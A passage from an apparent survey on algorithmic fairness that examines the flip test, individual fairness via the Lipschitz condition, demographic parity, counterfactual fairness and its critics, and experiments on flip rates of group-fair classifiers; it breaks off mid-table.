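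Adding parity creates a different problem, because credit scores then hardly affect who sees the better offer. Suppose, to simplify, that everyone in the minority has a low score. Parity requires them to see the better offer as often as the majority does. Low-scoring members of the majority are similar to the minority, so they must see it about as often too. Everyone then has nearly the same chance of seeing it.

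Dwork and colleagues propose to keep parity and to keep the Lipschitz condition within each group, but to relax it between the groups. They call this "fair affirmative action". It has two steps:

1. Match each member of the minority with one or more members of the majority, so that the matches as a whole are spread evenly over the majority. Keep the total distance as small as possible, and give similar people similar matches.
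2. Find the best Lipschitz classifier for the majority, then treat each member of the minority like their matches.

The employer could match each woman with a man who scores 0.2 higher. If each man's chance of an interview equals his score, a woman who scores 0.5 has a 70% chance and a man with the same score has a 50% chance. Both groups have an average chance of 60%. Dwork and colleagues accept this difference as part of preferential treatment. They add that relaxing the condition between groups makes sense if comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

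They also suggest changing the distance so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. A woman and her altered copy would then no longer be at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition would allow different decisions for them. The flip test would still count a changed decision as a failure.

### How much difference a parity correction needs

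In *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) study corrections that reach parity with the smallest average squared change in the predictions. They exclude constant predictions and pure noise, which satisfy both kinds of fairness but are useless.

Their example is a college that predicts students' grades from a test score. Suppose there are as many men as women, and that the predicted grade average is 3.0 for a man at the 70th percentile of men and 3.4 for a woman at the 70th percentile of women. The best correction gives both of them the average, 3.2, and averages the two groups' predictions in the same way at every other percentile. It treats people as similar if they have the same position within their own group, which Xu and Strohmer call relative similarity. Individual fairness in the usual sense depends on absolute similarity, which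 compares everyone on one scale. The flip test does too, since the altered copy keeps the same test score.

A college can also stop partway. For a number t between 0 and 1, the new prediction is

(1 − t) × original prediction + t × fully corrected prediction

With t = 0.5, the two students get 3.1 and 3.3. Such mixtures give the best possible trade-off between the size of the changes and the remaining gap between the groups, if the gap is measured by the average Wasserstein distance. This distance is similar to the earthmover distance but squares the distances.

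Xu and Strohmer proved that any such correction with t above 0 breaks the Lipschitz condition for every constant. They assume that the original predictions differ between the groups and that the correction can be applied to every possible prediction for members of either group. A flip test also needs the second assumption, because it runs the correction on altered records. The proof uses the earlier observation that the correction changes some prediction differently for men and women. Adding random noise with an average of zero does not help, because a man and a woman with that original prediction still get different predictions on average.

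A looser requirement has two limits, ε and δ. If two people's original predictions are less than ε apart, their new predictions must be less than δ apart, whatever their groups. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, this requirement allows two people with the same original prediction to receive slightly different new ones. Xu and Strohmer proved that the full correction satisfies it if no prediction changes by more than (δ − ε)/2.

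The employer's correction changes every score by 0.1, so δ must be at least 0.2 larger than ε. If the employer tolerates an extra difference of only 0.1, it can make half the correction. With a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores, it would then select 56.25% of the men and 43.75% of the women. The gap and the flip rate would both be 12.5%, half their largest values. The looser requirement limits differences between scores but not between decisions, since a difference of 0.1 can put two people on opposite sides of a threshold.

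Xu and Strohmer tried their formula on datasets of 20,454 law students and 1,994 American communities. They set limits at 30%, 60% and 90% of what the full correction would need, and found that the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the correction was compatible. These shares follow from the theorem, so the tests illustrate it but don't measure how many people a correction affects.

The guarantees in these tests are also weak. For a linear model of law students' grades, the upper bound on the change to any prediction was 0.959, so two students with nearly the same original prediction could end up about 1.9 apart on the scale of predicted grades if their predictions moved in opposite directions. Most students' predictions may change much less, but we cannot tell that from a worst-case bound.

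Partial corrections can also distribute the changes differently. Generali Lince and colleagues compared two penalties for the remaining gap. One, based on the Wasserstein distance, moves the whole population part of the way to parity. The other, based on total variation (how much of the two groups' distributions fails to overlap), brings some people fully to parity and leaves others as they were. Two models with equally large gaps might therefore treat the same person quite differently.

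### Parity through proxies

Many training methods use the sensitive attribute to measure the gap between groups but do not give it to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these "disparate learning processes". The finished models always pass the flip test, but the paper argues that they can still treat individuals badly.

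A model with an exact proxy for sex can apply a threshold of 0.6 to men and 0.4 to women without taking sex as an input. It makes the same decisions as the employer with two thresholds, but its flip rate is 0 instead of 25%. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex directly.

With weaker proxies, a model sometimes guesses a person's sex wrongly. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, each with a sex, hair length and years of work experience. Women had longer hair than men and less experience, about 5 years on average compared with about 11. Past hiring had depended only on experience, so employers had hired far more men.

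One experiment trained an existing attribute-blind method on 70% of the candidates and tested it on the rest. The model closed the gap between men and women, hiring women at about 105% of the men's rate, by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several men with too little experience because their hair was long. It would still pass the flip test, because it doesn't use gender as an input.

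Few employers would give a model hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at an American university. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers added artificial discrimination by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and field of interest, were weak predictors of gender. Given a random woman and a random man, a model trained to predict gender rated the woman as more likely to be female only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

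Even so, the correction, which was meant to help women, used these weak signals. On the half of the data kept for testing, it newly rejected 43 applicants, including 5 women whose other features were more typical of men. This is about 1% of the test applicants, so few people were harmed.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a method can favour people in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who studies machine learning would be at a disadvantage. The article warns that the resulting incentives could worsen the injustice the method is supposed to reduce.

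Separate thresholds avoid this problem because they select the people in each group with the highest estimated chances of success. Lipton and colleagues proved that these thresholds are also at least as accurate as any attribute-blind rule that selects the same share of each group. Once those shares are fixed, selecting anyone else lowers accuracy because it leaves out a stronger candidate from the same group. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows everyone's true chances, which real models only estimate.

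Lipton and colleagues then compared the two approaches on five public datasets. They measured parity as the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's rate, so 100% means equal rates. They set the separate thresholds so that accuracy matched that of the attribute-blind correction.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | No correction | Attribute-blind correction | Separate thresholds |
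|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employees leaving | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customers leaving | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The attribute-blind correction made the gap slightly larger on two of the five datasets. Lipton and colleagues say this is partly because the method they tested only approximates the constraint, so the results exaggerate the disadvantage of attribute-blind training in general. But *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) finds that a classifier without the attribute at decision time unavoidably makes additional errors, because it can't predict group membership perfectly. If the fairness requirement is too strict, the classifier may be unable to make useful predictions.

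Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that guessing the group is part of the best attribute-blind solution. They consider models that predict a number, such as a salary, for members of two groups. Under mild conditions, the most accurate model with parity needs only two facts about a person with features x. One is the expected outcome given those features, and the other is proportional to

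Δ(x) = P(A = 1 | x) / P(A = 1) − P(A = 0 | x) / P(A = 0)

This number is positive if the features are more typical of group 1 and negative if they are more typical of group 0. Two people with the same expected outcome can therefore get different predictions because one of them has features more typical of men. Earlier work proved a similar result for classifiers, whose best threshold for a person depends on how likely that person is to belong to each group.

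Generali Lince and colleagues found that guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction generally fails to achieve parity, and in their simulated data it left the gap in place. Their own method, which uses the expected outcome and Δ(x) together, aligned the two groups' predictions.

Divol and Gaucher also proved that every attribute-blind model with parity disturbs the order of people within a group, if the best unconstrained predictions lack parity and no one's features reveal their group with certainty. This includes the employer's model that uses only the skills test. A woman with long experience may be more likely to do well than another woman with a slightly better test result, but the model ranks her lower. Their definition of preserving order counts ties as failures, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction also fails.

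Divol and Gaucher showed that the best attribute-blind classifier may accept a candidate whom it would reject if it accepted more people overall. This could not happen if each candidate had a fixed score and the classifier accepted fewer people only by raising its threshold.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs do not establish how often trained models fail the flip test, or by how much. For separate thresholds on an attribute-blind score, the flip rate follows from the gap between the groups. But many in-processing methods give the model the sensitive attribute and penalize unequal rates, and the model can reduce that penalty in several ways.

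Suppose a model adds 0.05 to men's scores before training for parity, and men also have more experience. The training might remove the 0.05 and give experience less weight, which would bring the flip rate to 0. It might instead keep the weight on experience and add 0.10 to women's scores, which could flip more people than before. Either result could reach parity, so researchers have to train the model and count the flips.

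## Arguments over whether the flip test measures fairness

Counting flips is useful only if a flip is a sign of unfair treatment, and researchers disagree about whether it is. In the test's favour, the record and its altered copy differ only in the sensitive attribute, so if a deterministic model gives them different predictions, the model's direct use of that attribute must be the reason.

The test also doesn't require choosing a distance. According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, having to choose one has held back individual fairness even in personalized medicine, where a guarantee about groups is of little help to a patient.

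Fixed cut-offs often break the Lipschitz condition, but they can pass the flip test. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) point out that when people's features vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that meet the condition give everyone the same decision. The flip test never compares applicants with different incomes, so a bank with a fixed income limit can pass it.

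A failed test also produces evidence that a person can show to others. Ben-David and colleagues describe a student whom a university rejects and who later graduates with distinction from a similar university. This may show only that the first university misjudged the student. The complaint of unfairness is stronger if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. They conclude that fairness always involves a comparison, and that individual unfairness should always leave finite evidence, meaning that the decisions about a small set of people prove the violation, whoever else is in the data. Two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition.

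A violation of a group criterion such as equal approval rates can disappear as more decisions are made. Suppose a bank approves one woman and refuses one man, so its approval rates are 100% for women and 0% for men. If it then refuses a second woman and approves a second man, both rates become 50% and the violation disappears. But if the first man and the first woman had the same record apart from sex, their different outcomes would still be evidence against the bank.

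Ben-David and colleagues also want the evidence to identify who was mistreated. The flip rate alone does not identify them, because it combines refused women who would be approved as men with approved women who would be refused as men. Testers can report the two groups separately. It is harder to meet the definition's requirement that the people in the evidence be able to occur in the data. An altered copy is hypothetical and may describe someone who hardly exists, such as a woman listed as a husband. Ben-David and colleagues define another measure that accepts hypothetical people, but warn that it might be too strict.

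### What the altered copy leaves unchanged

Sex and race can influence the other fields in a record long before a bank or an employer reads it. If schools steered girls away from mathematics, or employers promoted men faster, changing only the sex in a woman's record leaves her school subjects and slower career as they were. The flip test therefore does not measure this influence.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a requirement that does. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that the attribute causes changed too. Working this out takes a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. In this small example, an employer decides whom to interview from years of experience:

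```
Sex (A) ---> Experience (X) <--- Other causes (U)
                   |
                   v
             Decision (Ŷ)
```

U stands for everything other than sex that affects experience, such as the age at which a person started work. It is not in the record, and sex does not influence it. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, and suppose that

X = U + 4A

In a hypothetical example, being a man adds four years of experience, perhaps because women more often interrupt their careers to care for children. An employer interviews everyone with at least 10 years of experience.

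Take a woman with 8 years of experience. Kusner and colleagues would calculate what would have happened to her as a man in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from her record. Here 8 = U + 0, so U is 8.
2. Action: set her sex to male in the equations.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on sex. She would have had 8 + 4 = 12 years of experience.

She would have got an interview as a man, so the model is not counterfactually fair. It passes the flip test because it does not receive her sex. The employer could instead calculate U by subtracting four years from every man's experience, and interview everyone whose U is at least 8. This rule is counterfactually fair but fails the flip test.

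| Rule | Woman with 8 years | Flip test: man with 8 years | Counterfactual: man with 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of experience | Refused | Refused | Interviewed |
| At least 8 years, after subtracting 4 for men | Interviewed | Refused | Interviewed |

The two requirements can therefore demand opposite things. They agree if the attribute influences nothing else that the model uses.

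Usually nobody can infer U exactly, so the definition compares probabilities:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here a is the person's actual group and a′ is any other group. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction that results from setting the attribute to a′ and recalculating its effects. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables the attribute does not influence.

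Kusner and colleagues also describe a case in which leaving out the sensitive attribute creates unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group drive red cars more often than other people but are no more aggressive. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges this group. In a linear model, adding race as an input solves the problem, because the model can then adjust for the group's preference for red cars. But the corrected model fails the flip test, since changing only the recorded race of a red car's owner changes the price.

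Defenders of the flip test can reply that it examines whether a model uses sex, which the employer controls, while the employer has little influence over what happened earlier in women's careers. The counterfactual is also impossible to check. In the example, data could at best show that men average four more years of experience. One woman may have lost ten years and another none, and the adjusted rule would treat both alike. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind such counterfactuals are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

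The basic definition of counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the sensitive attribute as unfair. But a university might think it acceptable for sex to influence which subjects people apply for. "Path-specific" versions of the definition allow exceptions like this, but someone has to decide which effects are acceptable.

Silva (2024), who helped propose the definition, discusses another objection in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, that it could treat an exceptional applicant with a disability as merely average. Suppose two law school applicants both score 160 on the admission test. The first has a disability and would have scored 168 without it. The second has no disability and would have scored 152 with one. A predictor that averages each person's two possible scores gives them 164 and 156, so the first applicant ranks higher for having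 reached 160 with a disability. This predictor is counterfactually fair because a person's two possible scores, and therefore their average, stay the same whichever score is real.

Silva takes the other objection more seriously. A business owner may face local prejudice that makes the business more likely to fail. A counterfactually fair prediction does not take this disadvantage into account, so an owner who gets the loan may be unable to repay it. Silva answers that society could share the risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, so that banks need not refuse the loan.

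### Whether it reduces to demographic parity

Under the adjusted rule, the employer interviews everyone whose U is at least 8. If U has the same distribution among women and men, the employer interviews the same share of each, which is demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, generalize this result to every counterfactually fair predictor, provided the background factors are independent of the attribute.

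They also argue that any predictor with parity is easy to make counterfactually fair. Their proof treats the predictor's output as the person's background factor, u. A new predictor that returns u does not change when the attribute changes, so it meets the definition.

Silva rejects this proof because calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. Suppose an employer interviews the half of each sex with the most experience. This satisfies parity, and a woman at the 70th percentile of women gets an interview. Whether she would have got one as a man depends on where she would have ranked among men. If being a man would add four years of experience for every woman, she would again be at the 70th percentile and get an interview. If it would add many years for some women and none for others, she might be at the 40th percentile and not get one.

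Silva's version of this example uses a correlation, ρ, between a person's experience as a woman and as a man. Nobody lives both lives, so ρ cannot be estimated from data. The same rule may be counterfactually fair for one value of ρ and unfair for another. Rosenblatt and Witter knew of a similar earlier result, and explain that they consider a setting where the analyst may choose the causal model. Their proof works in that setting, but if the analyst builds the causal model to make a predictor pass, the result is little evidence of how the predictor treats real people.

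A counterfactually fair model can still select unequal shares of each group. This can happen when the model uses parents' wealth, which is often associated with a person's race but not caused by it. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone troubled by such a case should protect additional attributes, such as the mother's race.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies the link between counterfactual fairness and parity to the University of California, Berkeley's 1973 admissions. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies parity in this case. The admissions would then fail both, even if every department ignored sex and so passed the flip test perfectly.

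The right group criterion may depend on how the data arose. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity in a setting with measurement error. It is equivalent to equalized odds if the outcome affects who appears in the data, and to calibration if the predictors do instead. Calibration means that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in each group. If the assumed causal structure is correct, measuring a group gap can then replace the counterfactual calculation.

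Rosenblatt and Witter also found that, on several datasets, two simple methods for reaching parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that one of the three was only a model that leaves out the sensitive attribute, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

### Whether anyone can change only a person's sex

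Counterfactual fairness treats sex as a variable that a researcher can change while the rest of a causal diagram works as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race can't be treated this way because social relations and meanings make up these categories. On this view, being a woman in a given society consists partly in what other people expect of women. If so, the diagram should not have an arrow from sex to caring for children, because the expectation that women care for children is part of the category, not one of its effects.

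Causal diagrams also assume that the other variables keep their meaning when one changes, which may be false. For example, an employer might take a two-year gap in a woman's work history as time spent with a child, and the same gap in a man's as unemployment. A flip test that changes only the applicant's sex may therefore also change what the gap indicates.

On this view, discrimination also includes more than the direct use of sex. A model that gives people lower scores for having cared for children may be penalizing part of what it means to be a woman in that society. A flip test that changes only the sex field would not detect this.

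The flip test can be defended against this criticism if its users claim only that it shows whether changing one field in a record changes the model's output. That result does not depend on what sex is. The test does not establish that the two records describe comparable people.

Silva defends causal claims about race more generally. Even if nobody could control all the components of race at once, some aspect of it could still be a cause. For instance, a researcher can change the name on a job application and see whether employers respond differently. This is a good answer to the claim that race is too complex to have effects, but a weaker one to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that some of the supposed effects are part of the category itself.

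### Whether group and individual fairness conflict in principle

When an employer lowers the threshold for women, a man may complain that he lost an interview to a woman with a lower score. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that such conflicts come from applying fairness measures without saying what injustice they are supposed to correct, not from a clash between two moral principles.

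Binns's main premise is that a judgement of who is similar depends on a view about why people differ. If a college believes that disadvantage costs students in group A an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test, it can add those points before comparing applicants, as some admissions offices do. The same belief could justify demographic parity. If the college believes instead that the groups differ because of free choices, it can compare raw scores or require calibration, which allows unequal admission rates. Binns sums up the options like this:

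| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Demographic parity |
| Personal choices | Raw distance | Calibration |

A conflict appears when someone combines measures from different rows. The flip test belongs with the raw distance, because it requires the same decision for a man and a woman with the same score. A college that adjusts scores by group to account for disadvantage will deliberately fail the test. According to Binns, an applicant who objects to the adjustment is disagreeing with the college about why the scores differ.

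The argument requires the two measures in each row to be compatible, and they may not be. If the average gap is 150 points and disadvantage explains 100 of them, the adjusted distance leaves a gap of 50 points, while parity leaves none. In the other row, calibration can require different scores for identical records. If women repay more often than men with the same record, a score that ignores sex will be too low for women and too high for men. Correcting the scores makes the model fail the flip test. Binns thinks a calibrated model is unlikely to favour a woman over a man with an equal repayment record, but that assumes sex adds no information about repayment beyond the record.

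Binns also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deeper sense. Some judges and philosophers hold that a decision should rest on a person's own circumstances, not on generalizations. But every predictive model generalizes from past data about people with similar features, even one with a perfect flip test score.

### Unfair models that pass

Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. An admissions system that rejects everybody treats similar applicants alike, but those who could have succeeded at college have good reason to complain. Defendants would also have good reason to complain if the makers of a crime risk score raised everyone's score by the same amount without justification. The flip test would not detect either problem, because neither makes predictions depend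 on the sensitive attribute.

Trying to remove unequal treatment can even lead a decision-maker to reject everyone. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a decision-maker accepts one of several similar people. If there are ten, the nine who were rejected can point to the successful applicant as evidence of unfairness. The decision-maker can remove all of that evidence by rejecting the tenth person too, which changes only one decision and helps nobody.

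Such cases show that similar treatment is not a complete definition of fairness, but they are not an objection to using the flip test as one check among several. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) adds that rejecting everyone is not necessarily discrimination, because it need not disadvantage people for belonging to a group.

Another pair of Fleisher's examples suggests that a fair model can fail the flip test. One university's model favours white applicants because racism on campus harms black students' results. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have had less access to preparation. Either model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition if the distance between applicants is chosen to suit it. Deciding which model is fair requires a moral judgement about which uses of race are acceptable, and the condition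 does not include that judgement.

Under the flip test, every use of race is a failure, so this choice does not arise. Fleisher criticizes a training method by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun on the same grounds, because it makes models insensitive to changes in the sensitive attribute and so corrective uses cannot count as fair. People who believe admissions should never depend on race will not see this as a defect.

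Two of Fleisher's other objections to individual fairness do not affect the flip test, because it compares records that are identical apart from the sensitive attribute. The first is that the people who judge how similar others are may share unconscious biases, which averaging their answers will not remove. The second is that some moral values may have no common measure, so no single number can express how different two people are.

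Räz shows that a decision-maker can also target a group without breaking the Lipschitz condition. Start with scores that satisfy it, then apply a function that never increases the distance between any two scores. The new scores satisfy the condition too. One such function, which Räz calls a folding map, reverses the order of scores between two points a and b:

- A score s below a stays the same.
- A score between a and b becomes 2a − s.
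- A score above b becomes s − 2(b − a).

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.50, and folds the scale between 0.50 and 0.60.

| | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four women | 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.42, 0.45 |
| Four men | 0.45, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 |

Before the change, the employer interviews all four women and three of the men. Afterwards, it interviews the same three men and no women. If the original score ignored sex, the flip rate is 0 before and after, because the change depends only on the score. The flip test is easier to cheat than the Lipschitz condition, since any function of a score that ignores the sensitive attribute will pass.

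Folding works only if the groups' scores have different distributions, and it also harms any men with scores in the affected range. A check for demographic parity would detect it in this example. Dwork and colleagues also propose that the employer choose the most useful model among those that meet the condition. This rules out folding if the employer wants good staff, but not if the employer is hostile.

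Räz also argues that the Lipschitz condition becomes very weak if the data describe people in so much detail that no two are similar. The employer could then treat each person as it liked. The flip test avoids this weakness because it creates, for each person, a record that differs only in the sensitive attribute.

### A group criterion with the same structure

In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) argues that a group criterion can serve the same purpose as the Lipschitz condition while avoiding its main difficulty. The criterion, base rate tracking, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates (how common the outcome is in each group). If 60% of women and 50% of men would repay a loan, women's average score should be 10 percentage points higher than men's.

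Half of this requirement has the same form as the Lipschitz condition:

difference in average scores ≤ difference in base rates

Both conditions allow unequal treatment only in proportion to a relevant difference. Base rates measure that difference between groups, but Eva argues that nothing comparable exists for individuals. A second model could learn which features make people similar, but someone would have to show that this model was fair, and equally accurate models might measure similarity differently. If people chose for themselves how to be compared, someone who underestimated racism might choose a measure that hides it.

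Eva admits that base rate tracking misses some unfairness. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified woman, the average score for women stays the same. The Lipschitz condition would detect the swap if it used a suitable measure of distance between individuals. Eva replies that nobody knows how to find such a measure, that the swap does not disadvantage women as a group, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect the practice if it were common.

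The main premise, that individual comparisons lack a principled distance, does not apply to the flip test. Base rate tracking also does not reliably detect flips. Among the ten loan applicants discussed earlier, the women's average score is 0.552 and the men's is 0.574. If men's repayment rate is 2.2 percentage points higher than women's, the bank satisfies base rate tracking exactly, even though four of its ten decisions depend on the applicant's recorded sex.

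## Experiments that measured the flip rate of group-fair models

Most experiments on fairness methods measure only the gaps between groups, and only a few also count flips. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight prediction tasks but didn't count flips. The methods significantly improved group fairness in only 46% of cases, and in 25% of cases they made both fairness and predictive performance worse. Because training a model for group fairness doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, a study of flips has to report the gap too.

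### Tests on randomly generated people

In the earliest of these experiments, the Themis study, Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models trained on the Adult or German Credit data. Eight came from ordinary learning methods such as logistic regression, and the other twelve came from four published methods for reducing group discrimination. One of the four limits how closely the model's output may vary with the sensitive attribute. Another builds a decision tree, a series of questions about a person's record, and chooses each question partly by how much it reveals about the sensitive attribute. The other two change the training data by relabelling, weighting or repeating records.

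Themis makes up its test cases at random, so in these cases sex has no connection with occupation or working hours. Proxies then have no effect on the gap between women and men, and any gap must come from the model's direct use of sex. Let a be the share of test cases that would get the favourable prediction only as a man, and b the share that would get it only as a woman. Then

Gap = |a − b|

Flip rate = a + b

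The gap on random test cases therefore can't be larger than the flip rate, as Galhotra and colleagues proved for any set of attributes. A few of the gaps they measured are slightly larger than the corresponding flip rates, presumably because both are estimated from samples.

One decision tree, trained on the Adult dataset to be fair between women and men, had a gap of 0.52% but a flip rate of 11.27%. The two formulas imply that about 5.9% of the test cases flipped in one direction and 5.4% in the other, so the flips nearly cancelled out in the gap.

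Changing race instead of sex flipped the same tree's prediction in 38.40% of cases. When Themis tested a model trained to be fair by race, changing sex flipped the prediction in 34.50% of cases. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that a method can reduce discrimination on one attribute and create it on another. This could happen if a tree that has to avoid questions about sex relies more on race.

When Themis changed the attribute that a model was trained to protect, eleven of the twelve fairness-trained models had flip rates below 4%. The eight ordinary models all had flip rates below 3%, so the fairness methods had little to improve. The tree with the 11.27% flip rate came from a method that the researchers reimplemented because they could not get the original code, although they checked that their version reproduced the published results. The tree's flip rate applies to random test cases,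 not to real people.

### Correcting a finished model

Lohia and colleagues used real records and tested two existing post-processing methods alongside their own.

The first, reject option classification, changes decisions about people whose scores are close to the threshold. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on fairness methods, describes how it gives favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable outcomes to the advantaged group within this band. If the threshold is 0.50 and the band reaches 0.05 to either side, the rule for a bank that wants to help women is:

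- Between 0.45 and 0.55, approve every woman and refuse every man.
- Outside this band, keep the model's decision.

This amounts to a threshold of 0.45 for women and 0.55 for men. If the model does not use sex, the prediction flips for everyone who scores between them, as with the employer's two thresholds, so the method produces flips by design.

The result can differ if the model already uses sex. Suppose it adds a fixed amount to the score of anyone recorded as male. Suppose also that the scores all applicants would get if recorded as female are spread evenly around the threshold, with 1% of applicants in every 0.01 of the scale.

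| Amount added for men | Flip rate before correction | Flip rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.16 | 16% | 6% |

In the third row, the correction exactly cancels the advantage for men. A person who would score 0.46 as a woman would score 0.56 as a man, and both scores are above their thresholds. A person who would score 0.44 as a woman would score 0.54 as a man, and both scores are below. In this example, reject option classification lowers the flip rate only if the model adds more than 0.05 for men. Adding the same amount for everyone also helps. If being recorded as a man raised some people's scores and lowered others', one pair of thresholds could not cancel both effects.

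The second method is the equalized odds correction of Hardt and colleagues, which randomly reverses a model's decisions with separate probabilities for approved women, refused women, approved men and refused men. Suppose the original model ignores sex, and the correction reverses 20% of refusals for women and none for men. Anyone the model refuses then has a 20% chance of approval if recorded as a woman and no chance if recorded as a man. The prediction would flip for a fifth of these people, even if the tester used the same random number for both records.

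Lohia and colleagues noticed that a correction for demographic parity can choose whose decisions to change, because parity depends only on how many people in each group get a favourable decision. Their method chooses the people who lose most from the model's use of the sensitive attribute:

1. Take a separate set of people from the disadvantaged group, change their recorded group, and measure how much each score rises.
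2. Mark the people whose scores rise most, with a cut-off that brings the two groups' approval rates close enough together.
3. Train a second model to recognise people like them from their other features.
4. When the second model recognises a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, give her the decision she would have got as a member of the other group.

This correction cannot raise the flip rate, because an applicant whom the second model identifies gets the same decision whichever group is on her record, and the correction does not change anyone else's decisions.

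The researchers compared the three methods on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with two sensitive attributes in each, over 25 random splits of the data. Both existing methods sometimes raised the flip rate. The researchers' own method consistently reduced both the flip rate and the gap, lost little accuracy, and had the lowest flip rates on German Credit and COMPAS. Reject option classification came closer to parity than their method in five of the six tasks. On Adult, it lost accuracy but had the lowest flip rate. That low flip rate could occur if the original model, a logistic regression, gave men and white people a large and fairly uniform advantage.

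Lohia and colleagues published these results as bar charts without exact figures, so their study is better evidence that group corrections can raise the flip rate than of the size of the increase. The comparison also favours their method, because it was the only one of the three designed to reduce flips.

### Changing the training data

Reweighing gives each training record a weight, so that the outcome no longer depends on group membership in the weighted data. The weight for a person in group a with outcome y is

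w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The top of the fraction is how common this combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. If few women in the data repaid their loans, each woman who did gets a weight above 1.

Whether reweighing reduces flips depends on why the groups' outcomes differ. In one case, women and men have the same experience, qualifications and other features, but past managers rated women lower. After reweighing, sex no longer helps predict the rating, so training should not make a model rely on it.

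Now suppose that the difference comes entirely from experience. A company has records of 100 men and 100 women, and 80 of the men but only 20 of the women are experienced. For both sexes, 60% of experienced people and 20% of inexperienced people did well in the job. In total, 52 men and 28 women did well. Reweighing raises the women's success rate to 40% and lowers the men's to 40%, but it does not change the fact that more of the men are experienced. The success rates within each kind of applicant therefore change:

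| | Original data | Weighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced men | 60% | 48% |
| Experienced women | 60% | 72% |
| Inexperienced men | 20% | 13% |
| Inexperienced women | 20% | 30% |

A model that learned the original rates and interviewed everyone above 50% would interview all the experienced applicants. The gap would be 60 percentage points, and no decision would flip if recorded sex were changed. A model that learned the weighted rates would interview only experienced women. The gap would shrink to 20 points, but the flip rate would be 50% because every experienced applicant's decision would depend on recorded sex.

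Fair-SMOTE balances the data by generating artificial records, based on real ones, until every combination of group and outcome is equally common. It then removes training records that could teach the model to discriminate. According to Peng and colleagues, it finds these by changing the sensitive attribute in each record and checking whether a model's prediction changes. Using this flip test during training doesn't guarantee that the final model will pass one.

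Peng and colleagues tested both methods, along with reject option classification, in the study that introduced their own method, FairMask. They used random forests, split each dataset into 80% training and 20% test data, and repeated this 20 times. Besides Adult and COMPAS, the datasets covered customers of a Portuguese bank, heart patients in Cleveland, credit card holders in Taiwan and users of medical care in the United States.

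Each cell below gives the median gap in favourable predictions, in percentage points, followed by the median flip rate, in per cent. The table leaves out German Credit because its records do not reliably give the borrower's sex.

| Dataset and attribute | No correction | Reweighing | Fair-SMOTE | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18 / 20 | 15 / 2 | 20 / 18 | 18 / 24 |
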